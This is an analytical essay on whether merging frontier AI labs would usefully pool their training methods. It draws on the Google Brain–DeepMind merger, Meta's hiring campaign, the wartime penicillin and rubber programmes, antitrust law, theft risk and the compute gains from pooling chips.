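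Karpathy then set an AI agent to look for more. Kahn's *'The Karpathy Loop'* (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that together they cut the training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a gain of 1.12x, and that all of them carried over to a network twice as deep. A merged project could have many methods that all combine well and still gain very little if the leader's recipe is already well tuned.

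Larger open models show that methods from different labs can work in the same network. *Apertus* (2025) tested design changes separately on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then combined six of them in a model twice that size. The larger model reached the same training loss with 30–40% fewer tokens, which is a compute multiplier of 1.4x to 1.7x. At least one of the six, a change to the loss, is meant to discourage memorising text rather than to improve efficiency.

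Yandex went further, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next design and adding Moonshot's attention mechanism, Attention Residuals and Muon. In tests on models with 5 to 15 billion parameters, Attention Residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 and raised MMLU-Pro scores by about 3 points. The finished model uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters per token. It beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which uses 13 billion per token, on eight of ten tests of factual, school and expert knowledge. However, nine of the ten tests were in Russian, and Yandex built most of them.

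Combining the methods took extra work. Yandex ran small experiments to predict the best learning rate, and found that at this rate some values inside the mixture-of-experts layers grew out of control. It had to add a penalty to the training objective to keep them stable. Yandex also trained the model on its own data, so the comparison with DeepSeek doesn't isolate the value of the borrowed methods.

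### Rare large finds

The gains discussed above are small, but a few large ones account for most past progress. Measured in logarithms, the Transformer alone makes up 72% of the gains up to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. Josephson guesses that methods that need a lot of compute to show their value account for perhaps 99% of the total gain, and nearly all such methods his team could find were the Transformer and its derivatives. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain may come from a handful of changes.

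Progress may have been even more lopsided than this. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a 2x gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later estimates of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP. In both, the gain keeps growing with compute.

If private methods are distributed this way, the average pooling gain is a poor guide to the likely one. Suppose that small methods are worth 1.8x to a merged project, and that there is also a one in ten chance that some rival has a compatible method worth 10x which the leader lacks. The project then has a 90% chance of gaining 1.8x and a 10% chance of gaining 18x. The average gain is 3.4x, so a government that planned on the average would usually get less than it expected.

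The one-in-ten figure is invented, and it may be too high for today's leading labs, since a lab with a 10x method would probably be the leader already. Large gains also seem to spread fast. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to 10x more pretraining compute, and OpenAI's public lead in reasoning models lasted about four months. Forethought adds that scale-dependent methods get easier to find as compute grows, because even a bad version clearly beats the old method. Labs with similar amounts of compute might therefore find the same high-gain method at about the same time.

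A method that only helps at large scale can look like a failure in a small test. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory attention needs. Researchers tested it in 2019, mostly on small models that had plenty of memory, and its benefits became clear only as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better. A smaller lab may have rejected such a method, and a merged project could find it in that lab's records and retest it at scale. But the leader has its own rejected ideas to retry, so its rivals' records would help only if they contained something the leader's researchers never thought to test.

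## Moving methods from one lab to another

A rival's method doesn't improve the leading lab's training recipe until engineers get it working there. The fifth premise of the argument for pooling is that they can do this before the method is out of date or the leader discovers it independently. No two of today's leading labs have merged, so the closest evidence comes from a merger inside Google, a hiring campaign at Meta, and two American industrial programmes from the Second World War.

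### Why a written method may not work elsewhere

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None managed it from written descriptions alone. The ones that succeeded had spent time with someone who had already built one. Even the builders couldn't always say which details mattered, because some of their knowledge was tacit.

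Large training runs also depend on tacit knowledge. In 2022 Meta published its logbook from training a 175-billion-parameter model, during which hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. A reader can learn from the log what the engineers did about each problem, but it is much harder to learn whether a jump in the loss will settle by itself or set the work back a week. An engineer who has worked on five such runs can often tell, but might struggle to write down a rule.

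A merger brings those engineers along, but other obstacles remain even if everybody is keen to help.

Each lab has its own training program, built up over years, and a method often relies on parts of it that nobody thinks to mention. Suppose a lab reports that its new optimiser gives a 1.3x gain in effective compute, but the gain depends on the lab's code initialising the network's weights at an unusual scale. Engineers who copy only the optimiser into another lab's code will see no gain, and will have to work out whether the method doesn't help in their program or whether they made a mistake. The training results look the same in both cases, so this can take longer than writing the code did.

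Labs also tune their methods to their own hardware. Google trains on its own TPU chips, OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia's GPUs, and Anthropic uses both as well as Amazon's Trainium chips. These chips differ in how much memory they have and how fast they exchange data, so a network layout that keeps one kind busy may leave another idle. Software that gets more arithmetic out of a TPU is mostly useless on a GPU. A merged project could keep using that software on the chips it suits, so the hardware differences matter less than they might seem to. Methods can also depend on model size, as DeepSeek found with the learning rates for its two V4 models.

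Reinforcement learning environments should be the easiest thing to move, because they are separate from the network and any model can attempt them. But their tasks have to be the right difficulty for the model being trained, as Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. A model learns nothing from a task that is too easy and never earns a reward on one that is too hard, and the only way to tell whether a task suits a model is to have the model try it many times. A trailing lab will have set its tasks' difficulty for a weaker model, so the strongest lab, whose gain is the one that counts, may find many of its rivals' environments too easy.

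Data can come with legal restrictions. Publishers license their archives to particular companies, and users agree to one company's privacy policy when they type into its chatbot. A government that buys a lab outright would probably inherit most of its contracts, while one that only orders labs to cooperate would not. Sharing some data would be awkward in either case. Kan and colleagues report that Meta has begun recording its employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements to create training tasks, and that it strengthened the privacy protections after staff objected. Those employees haven't agreed to share their recordings with Meta's competitors.

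### From disclosure to a finished model

No lab has published a timetable for what would follow if three labs merged and agreed to share everything. The durations in this table are therefore rough guesses, based on what labs have disclosed about ordinary training runs.

| Step | Rough time | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Choose candidate methods | 2–6 weeks | Researchers' time and candour |
| Test each one in small models | 1–3 months | Engineers who know both codebases |
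| Test them together at rising scale | 2–4 months | Chips |
| Pretrain the full model | 2–3 months | Chips |
| Post-train and evaluate it | 1–3 months | Chips and staff |

Each lab first lists its methods and the evidence for them, and the labs cross off any that the others already have. The next step takes longer, because engineers have to rewrite each remaining method for the host lab's code and train small networks with and without it. They should do this at several sizes to find out whether the method's multiplier grows with scale. AI agents can now do a lot of this work, as one did for Karpathy's nanochat, so writing code is probably no longer the slowest part.

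Methods interact, so the third step is to combine the ones that worked and train larger and larger models with them, perhaps with ten times the compute at each stage. Some problems appear only at this step, such as the runaway values that Yandex found in its mixture-of-experts layers. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta calls its version a "scaling ladder", in which each generation of models validates the last before the company trains a bigger one. It makes sense to use months of a huge cluster's time on the full run only after this step.

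The steps add up to between 6 and 15 months. A merged project could shorten this by overlapping them and using its extra chips to run more tests at once. It could also get some gains early by using new environments or a better way of scoring answers to post-train a model the leader has already pretrained, which might take two or three months in total. Changes to the architecture or pretraining data have to wait for the next big pretraining run.

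If methods improve 6x a year, the leader alone would improve by 3.8x in nine months. The merged project can make the same progress only if its researchers keep inventing while they integrate each other's methods. For example, pooling might give a 1.8x gain, but integration might take up a third of the research effort for nine months. If progress slows in proportion on a logarithmic scale, the project loses a factor of 3.8^(1/3), or about 1.6x, and ends up only 1.15x ahead of where the leader would have been alone.

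Pooling could also produce a net loss. If the leader would have matched half of the rivals' advantage in those nine months by itself (again on a logarithmic scale), the remaining gain from pooling is about 1.3x, less than the 1.6x lost to integration. This calculation is pessimistic, because the rivals' staff could do much of the porting and leave the leader's researchers free. But they know the leader's code least, so the leader's engineers would have to spend some time teaching them. The losses from integration would also end after the first year or so, while the merged project would keep the additional researchers.

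### Google Brain and DeepMind

On April 20, 2023, Google merged its two main AI research groups, Brain and DeepMind. Brain was the Google Research team that had produced the Transformer, and DeepMind was the London lab that Google had bought in 2014. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as the company's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. In a statement quoted in Neowin's *Google merges its two AI teams, Brain and DeepMind*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that a single team "backed by the computational resources of Google" would significantly speed up progress.

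DeepMind and the Google team that built PaLM already had the same employer and the same kind of chips, but their methods had not fully merged. DeepMind published the Chinchilla result in March 2022. A week later Google presented PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 780 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per parameter. The optimal ratio according to Chinchilla was about 20. Google had probably finished training PaLM before the result came out, and it released PaLM 2, a smaller model trained on far more text, in May 2023. A public method from a sister team, worth perhaps 2x to 4x in effective compute, therefore took over a year to reach Google's main language model.

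Google announced its first Gemini models in December 2023, less than eight months after the merger, and released the strongest, Gemini Ultra, in February 2024. Google reported that Ultra beat the previous best results on 30 of 32 academic tests. Ultra was roughly level with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train Ultra, more than twice its estimate for GPT-4. If those estimates are about right, two of the world's strongest research groups together used more compute than OpenAI had used a year or so earlier to get a similar result.

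The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind is a poor test of pooled methods. Google was already training Gemini in May 2023, only weeks after the merger, so most of the training recipe must have come from work the two groups did before it. The merger also let Google concentrate its compute on one large language model effort, whereas Brain and DeepMind had each been training their own models.

Later Gemini models had more time to benefit. Kan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that Google had briefly been in the spotlight with Gemini 3 Pro, but that the frontier increasingly felt like a race between OpenAI and Anthropic. By November, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). If combining two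 leading labs reliably gave a lasting multiplier of 5x or more, Google's position three and a half years after the merger would be surprising. It is compatible with a one-off gain of 1.5x in 2023, because a gain of that size could no longer be distinguished from the effects of everything else Google and its rivals have done.

### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta tried to get rivals' know-how by hiring the people who had it. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a rebuilt AI organisation (Fortune, July 2026). By the end of June 2025 Meta had hired at least 14 researchers from other labs, according to Kan and colleagues. Most came from OpenAI and a handful from Anthropic and Google, and some had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Later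 hires included a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines.

The first model from the new organisation came out on April 8, 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) describes nine months of rebuilding the company's pretraining, including the architecture, optimisation and choice of data. Meta compared the old and new recipes by training a series of small models, fitting a scaling law to them, and working out how much compute each recipe needed to reach the same capability. The new recipe needed less than a tenth as much compute as the one behind Llama 4 Maverick.

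Meta's gain of more than 10x in a year is weaker evidence than it sounds that new hires bring methods with them, because Meta's old recipe was a year old and, by most accounts, weak. At the rates estimated earlier, the whole field would have improved 2.7x to 6x in that time. That leaves a factor of roughly 1.7x to 3.7x, or somewhat more, to be explained by catching up from a bad starting point, Meta's own research, and what the new staff remembered from their old jobs. Even if the hires produced the whole gain, they brought knowledge from leaders to a follower, and the strongest lab can't make the same gain by merging with its followers.

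According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index at launch. But Kan and colleagues found that it trailed two open models of the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most tests. They did not expect Meta to catch up with Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of 2026, even if things went well.

In October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, reported that Full scored 56 on Artificial Analysis's index at the time, two points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and three ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the index with a harder version that gives 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. On this version, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and GPT-6 Astra 57. Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and Google was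 next with 50. Artificial Analysis also tested Muse Wonder Full, which therefore can't have scored above 50.

Meta went from nearly level to at least eight points behind, though neither model had changed. Perhaps its training had covered the older tests better, or the new mix has more of what Meta's rivals are good at. The ordinary Muse Wonder scored 44 in November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). That is two points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 21 below Claude Fable 5.2.

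Meta's compute also changed a great deal over the same period. Meta trained the Wonder models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data centre site, and its *Muse Wonder* (2026) attributes the models' better results on unfamiliar tasks to larger base models. Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, though Meta uses some of it to recommend posts and make advertisements. Meta also assigned about 3,000 engineers to build reinforcement learning tasks full time. Because these changes happened together, nobody outside the company can say how much the hires' knowledge contributed.

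After hiring, Meta took nine months to produce a modest model with a new recipe and 14 months to produce a large one, near the upper end of the range in the table. However, Meta was rebuilding nearly everything, while a merged project would start with the leader's working recipe and add to it. The reorganisation also caused upheaval among existing staff. One of three people Meta hired from OpenAI's compute team in April had left by July because of the culture of Meta's infrastructure organisation, according to Kan and colleagues. A merged project could lose tacit knowledge in the same way, especially if its staff had not chosen to join it.

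### Penicillin

Governments have made rival companies share know-how before, and the best-known success is American penicillin. A team at Oxford had purified the drug and shown that it worked, but British firms couldn't mass-produce it during a bombing campaign. In the summer of 1941 two of the Oxford scientists, Howard Florey and Norman Heatley, took their techniques to the United States. Heatley stayed for months to work with a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Illinois and then with the drug company Merck, and could demonstrate the techniques to both in person.

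American firms hesitated to make penicillin until government scientists reported better yields. In 1943 the War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, chose 21 companies to make the drug and gave them top priority on construction materials, according to NDHI's *Medical Innovation*. The government also forced the firms to share technical information and production processes, some of them patented, with one another and with the state, according to Sampat's *Intellectual property rights and pharmaceuticals* (2015). In 1941 the Attorney General had announced that the government wouldn't prosecute approved industry committees under antitrust law, Time reported that year.

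It is hard to know what the companies held back, though the government would hardly have used compulsion if they had been eager to share. The terms of a parallel project give some idea of how carefully they guarded their positions. Chemists in both countries were trying to synthesise penicillin without using mould, and the British and American governments negotiated a tiered agreement for the patents. Only Merck would get free licences to everything, while firms that had contributed less would get narrower rights, as Medicines Law & Policy's *Ensuring IP rights aren't a barrier to scaling up* (2021) describes. Nobody used the agreement, because even with their chemistry pooled, the researchers found no commercially viable synthesis in time.

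Growing the mould went far better, with yields rising from 4 units per millilitre of broth in 1941 to 900 in 1944, a 225-fold gain. Yield corresponds to A, the efficiency of the method, and tank volume corresponds to C. Total American output grew about 80-fold between 1943 and 1944, as new plants opened and yields rose.

Historians don't agree on how much of the gain came from exchanging know-how, and the record may not be enough to settle it. Sampat, drawing on earlier histories, calls the wartime effort a great success, but it also came with subsidies, technical assistance and a guaranteed buyer, which made the work profitable despite the compulsory sharing. Bud (2011), in *Innovators, deep fermentation and antibiotics*, argues that historians have tended to overlook how people developed and spread fermentation know-how. He traces it to a network in America and Europe that was making citric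 and gluconic acid with microbes before the war. If he is right, the firms could absorb the new methods quickly because some already knew a closely related craft. Much of the 225x also came from things that nobody knew in 1941, such as better strains of mould, many of them from public and university laboratories. An exchange can spread new discoveries quickly, but they don't count as a gain from pooling what each firm already had.

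### Synthetic rubber

The rubber programme began with a failed transfer. The German chemical company IG Farben had developed Buna S, a synthetic rubber good enough for tyres. In 1939 it gave its American partner, Standard Oil of New Jersey, the patent rights for countries outside Germany but refused to share the technical know-how. The Americans had a description of the rubber and the right to make it, but had to work out much of the manufacturing themselves.

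Japan then cut off most of America's natural rubber. In December 1941, Standard Oil and the four big tyre makers (Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and US Rubber) agreed to share patents and technical information under a government body, the Rubber Reserve Company. By the following March they had settled on a common recipe, and Firestone produced its first bale under the programme in April. The government paid for the plants and the companies ran them. Output of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from 231 tons in all of 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945.

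The economist Robert Solo and the historian Peter Morris, who both studied the synthetic rubber programme at length, are more critical of its research. The companies were very good at scaling up a known recipe, but their shared research, which ran into the 1950s, produced few big advances. The tougher "cold" rubber of the late 1940s drew on German work that Allied investigators found after the war, and Goodrich made a synthetic copy of natural rubber in 1954 with private money. One explanation is that companies had little reason to contribute their best ideas to a pool that competitors could use for free. The firms probably held back later research effort more than secrets they already had in 1941.

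### How far the cases carry over

In most of these cases, skilled people moved along with the methods. Money, plants or chips also grew enormously in all four, so none of them can be used to calculate a reliable multiplier for shared know-how alone. Looking only at output would credit pooling with gains that came from building more factories.

The wartime programmes quickly brought 21 drug companies, or four tyre makers, up to a common recipe, then ran that recipe in every plant the government could build. For AI labs the equivalent is running the strongest lab's recipe on everyone's chips, which the gain from pooling chips already includes. Pooling methods adds a further gain only if the strongest lab improves by learning from the others. The strongest penicillin firm probably did improve this way, since all the firms were near the beginning of a new technology. Today's leading labs have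 spent years refining recipes that already work, which makes them more like the rubber companies after 1945.

Researchers in a merged AI project should share ideas more freely than companies in the rubber pool did. They would have one employer, so they would lose less by sharing an idea than a company that still had to compete with the recipient. Some would still hold back because they expected to return to a rival later, or because their standing in the project depended on knowledge only they had. A government could reduce that problem with pay and secure jobs, but it could do little to shorten the months that the tests and the full training run take.

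## Sharing methods without merging the labs

The wartime drug and rubber companies pooled know-how without merging, so a government that wants AI labs to learn from each other may not have to merge them. Some of the labs' knowledge already reaches the leading lab as people change jobs and companies release models, which weakens the sixth premise of the argument for pooling, that this knowledge wouldn't reach the leader otherwise. Labs could also sell or swap methods by contract, so the gain from a merger is only what the leader couldn't have got without one.

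### Hoarding and trade

People have long disagreed about whether a leading lab would trade its secrets. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to take over the world if it wanted to. In his model, each project can use its own private discoveries plus everybody's public ones. A leader that publishes nothing therefore has more ideas to work with than any rival, even if the rivals together discover far more. He expected the leading companies to "go quiet" at some point and rely on money from investors, a parent company or a government for five years or so. He noted that DeepMind was already losing its parent about a billion dollars a year.

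Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, replied that the model leaves out trade. Most projects rely heavily on other people's private innovations, which they pay to use. Companies sell the use of their inventions to fund new ones, so a company that refuses to sell will end up with fewer inventions and less money for compute than its competitors. Kokotajlo agreed that this holds in the long run, but thought a well-funded project could hoard its inventions for years before it mattered. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested that companies could sell the use of an invention without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search algorithms.

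In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a different mistake in his argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If everyone starts discovering things ten times as fast, a one-year lead requires ten times as many ideas. When every project hoards everything, the leader's lead in time stays the same, just as two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart stay three seconds apart as they speed up. But if 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, which help its rivals just as much, its lead in time shrinks as progress speeds up.

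A lead of a given length is worth more effective compute when methods improve faster. So if labs keep nearly all their methods secret, and each is a few months ahead on something different, the gain from pooling grows as progress speeds up, but it may hardly grow if most new ideas are public.

The labs have since published less about their methods, much as Kokotajlo expected. OpenAI published the size and training set-up of GPT-3 in 2020 and withheld both for GPT-4 in 2023. Christiano was right that the labs would need to trade, but instead of training methods they sell access to finished models, which is Wei Dai's solution, and buy inputs from each other. Google, for example, supplies chips to Anthropic and owns part of it. Keeping methods secret hasn't given any lab a growing lead, since OpenAI's public lead in reasoning models lasted only about four months. Kokotajlo has been closer to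 the truth on the narrower question of whether rivals would sell each other their training methods.

Labs rarely trade methods, partly because of a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't tell what a piece of information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for free. This is especially awkward for training methods, because a lab has to try a rival's method in its own recipe to learn its worth there.

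The other reason is that a swap helps the weaker lab more, so the leader would rather pay cash for a rival's useful method. But the rival may not want to sell one of its few advantages. A merger avoids both problems, because nobody has to put a price on a method or worry about strengthening a competitor.

### What each arrangement would transfer

A patent licence gives a lab permission to use a method, but labs rarely lack permission. Google holds a patent on the Transformer, and every leading lab trains Transformers anyway. Labs mostly keep their training methods secret instead of patenting them, because a patent requires them to publish the method and they would struggle to prove that a rival was using it inside its own data centre. Cross-licences, in which two companies exchange permissions, have the same limitation. So do patent pools, in which many companies license their patents as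 a bundle. Pools work well for standards like MPEG-2 video, where every manufacturer needs the same patents to make compatible products, but two labs' training recipes don't have to be compatible.

A licence can also cover know-how. The biggest example in AI is Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, in which it had invested about $13 billion. Under the terms they announced in October 2025, Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. Microsoft's own large models were well behind OpenAI's at the time. That gap is only weak evidence that a licence fails to pass on know-how, because the previous agreement had restricted Microsoft from pursuing AGI by itself.

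Other companies bought a licence and hired the people who built the technology. In 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the technology of the chatbot start-up Character.AI, and hired its founders. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had helped invent the Transformer and became a leader of the Gemini project. The same year Microsoft reportedly paid around $650 million to the start-up Inflection and hired most of its staff. Both sellers were giving up on building leading models themselves, so, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, they had little to lose by handing over what they knew.

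In a joint research venture, rivals fund new work together and share the results. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers formed Sematech, with about $100 million a year from the government. They planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but members wouldn't share their most valuable process secrets, so the venture turned to improving the equipment they all bought from suppliers. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that Sematech cut members' research spending by about $300 million a year, which suggests that they duplicated less work. AI labs could jointly pay for reinforcement learning environments or chip software. That would make future progress cheaper, but would transfer little of what each lab already knows.

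Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, propose a much deeper venture among mid-sized powers, citing CERN and Airbus as precedents. Its members would pool chips, researchers and data. They argue that most of the data needed for frontier models is already public, but that the most expensive kind, which experts write or label, usually belongs to private companies, so members would share the cost of making it. This could help countries that are behind. The proposal is less informative about what the strongest lab could learn from its rivals, because the countries involved don't have a leading lab.

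A government could also order an exchange, as the American government did with penicillin. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President direct industry for national defence, to make Anthropic allow unrestricted military use of its AI (Bloomberg Law, *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military*, 2026). Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) argues that whether the Act allows this depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides.

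Ordering Anthropic to teach OpenAI how to train a model would be a much bigger step than demanding the use of a finished one. The government would probably have to pay Anthropic, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. Even if Anthropic had to hand over its files, the government couldn't force its researchers to explain them well.

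### What American law allows

Antitrust law doesn't forbid rivals from sharing research. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually judge research collaborations under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing methods should make better models cheaper, but labs that share everything have less reason to try to outdo each other, and they could end up discussing prices or release dates when they meet.

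The two federal antitrust agencies had guidelines that gave more certainty, but withdrew them in December 2024. The agencies had said they wouldn't normally challenge a research collaboration if at least three comparable independent efforts remained outside it. A pool of the leading American labs would have struggled to meet that test. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of antitrust experts, most respondents opposed a special exemption for AI safety agreements, but many wanted new guidance. One pointed to a Supreme Court case that may prevent courts from weighing lost competition against benefits such as safety. A national security defence of pooling would face the same difficulty.

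Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint ventures by the rule of reason, which means weighing their effects on competition instead of treating them as automatically illegal. If members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, anyone who successfully sues them can recover only actual damages, not the usual triple damages. But the Act generally doesn't protect an agreement that requires members to share inventions made outside the venture. Labs could volunteer existing methods, but a contract that required each lab to share them would probably fall outside the protection.

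Section 708 of the Defense Production Act looks more promising. It lets the President bring companies together to make a voluntary agreement when there may be a direct threat to national defence, and gives those who follow the agreement a defence against antitrust suits. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, officials from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission attend the meetings where companies draw up the agreement, and the meetings are transcribed verbatim. The Attorney General must then find in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. The agreement lasts five years and can be renewed, but the government can end it at any time. Trade secrets can stay out of the public record, though officials may inspect participants' records.

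The government used this power in April 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) approved a revised agreement for a consortium that is trying to secure fuel for nuclear reactors. Section 708 is exempt from the Act's expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). But under the stopgap law described in the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, the President's power to make companies put federal contracts first expires on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. A House bill would renew that power until 2031 but restrict its use to declared emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

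A government could give labs legal protection for exchanging training methods without any new law. But it couldn't use section 708 to make the strongest lab join, and that lab has the least to gain from sharing.

### What the labs share now

The main channel between the leading labs is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. Training methods aren't among the categories the Forum has described. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models for safety problems in 2025, but only by running the models, without seeing how the other company had trained them. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials do similar outside evaluations of new models before release, according to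 the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

Just Security reports that the law isn't clear enough for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies directly, even about security. In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* to fix this. It would protect exchanges of information or "assistance", which includes software, data and staff. That is broad enough to cover almost any training method, but the exchange must be exclusively for security, and recipients must have controls that limit other uses. A lab could share a technique that stops a model from helping to make bioweapons, but if the technique also cut training costs, a recipient that used it for that purpose would risk losing its protection.

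The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit AI development, if their only purpose is to reduce security risks and the companies notify the Justice Department first. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, but the administration dismissed the request (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A lawsuit filed in September accuses four of them of having already made such an agreement illegally (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). No leading lab seems to have asked for permission to pool training methods, although antitrust law would probably accept pooling more easily than a joint slowdown. This suggests antitrust law isn't the main thing stopping labs from pooling.

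### One breach could expose everything

A forum where researchers from three labs explained their methods to each other would be a much better target for thieves than a single lab, and thieves have already stolen from single labs. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. Ding had been copying files to a personal account for about a year.

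The risk that pooling adds depends on the arrangement. Suppose there are three labs, and each site that stores methods has a 20% chance of a serious theft in a given year, independent of the others.

| Arrangement | Thief gets the leader's methods | Thief gets every lab's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate labs | 20% | 0.8% |
| Three labs that exchange all their methods | 49% | 49% |
| One merged project | 20% | 20% |

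Sharing methods without merging the labs is the least secure option, because every method is stored at three sites and a thief only has to break into one. A merger leaves the leader's own methods as safe as before, but makes it much more likely that a thief gets every lab's methods at once.

Pooling may still be a good bet against foreign rivals. Suppose the leader's methods are 2.4 times as efficient as those of the best foreign lab, and pooling multiplies that lead by 1.8, to about 4.3. A complete theft would eliminate either lead. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the merged project still keeps the larger lead unless its chance of theft is above about 52%. The exchange has a 49% chance of theft, just under that limit. A government that cares more about the worst case than the average would want a much lower risk.

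Timing makes the tradeoff worse. The labs would have to write down their methods at the start, but the first large model to use them might come 6 to 15 months later. Until then, a thief could take the full list when the project had gained almost nothing from it. Writing methods down for colleagues at another lab also makes them easier for a thief to understand.

But one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for wanting a state project is that a single project would be easier to guard. It could have government counterintelligence, vetted staff and a few secure sites, and the 20% might fall to 5%. The Manhattan Project had much of this, and Soviet spies got in anyway. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb, but it also had to produce plutonium. A foreign lab that already has chips could start using a stolen training recipe much sooner.

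The Manhattan Project told most workers only what they needed to know for their own jobs, to limit what spies could learn. A merged AI project could do the same, but researchers who can't see each other's methods can't combine them.

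## Pooled methods compared with pooled chips

A merged project can use a rival's data centres without learning how the rival trained its models. Chips are also easier to count than secret training methods, because they use electricity and somebody has to pay for them. The gain from pooling chips is therefore easier to get and to estimate than the gain from pooling methods.

### How much compute a merger would add

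Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 that merging the labs would multiply the largest project's compute by four to five. The estimate comes from a note to a calculation about a national project with the budget of the Apollo programme, about $244 billion a year. Such a project could train a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. But most of that compute would come from new chips, which a government could buy for one lab without merging labs.

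The four-to-five-fold figure covers only the merger and assumes the merged project spends the same fraction of its compute on its biggest training run as the largest lab does. Training compute has been growing about 4x a year, so the merger would bring scaling forward by about a year.

Berg and Ho don't list the companies they counted. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives newer estimates for five labs at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed.

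| Lab | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five had about 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI. If Google DeepMind's true figure is at the top of its range, DeepMind was the largest lab and the gain from pooling falls to about 2.8 times.

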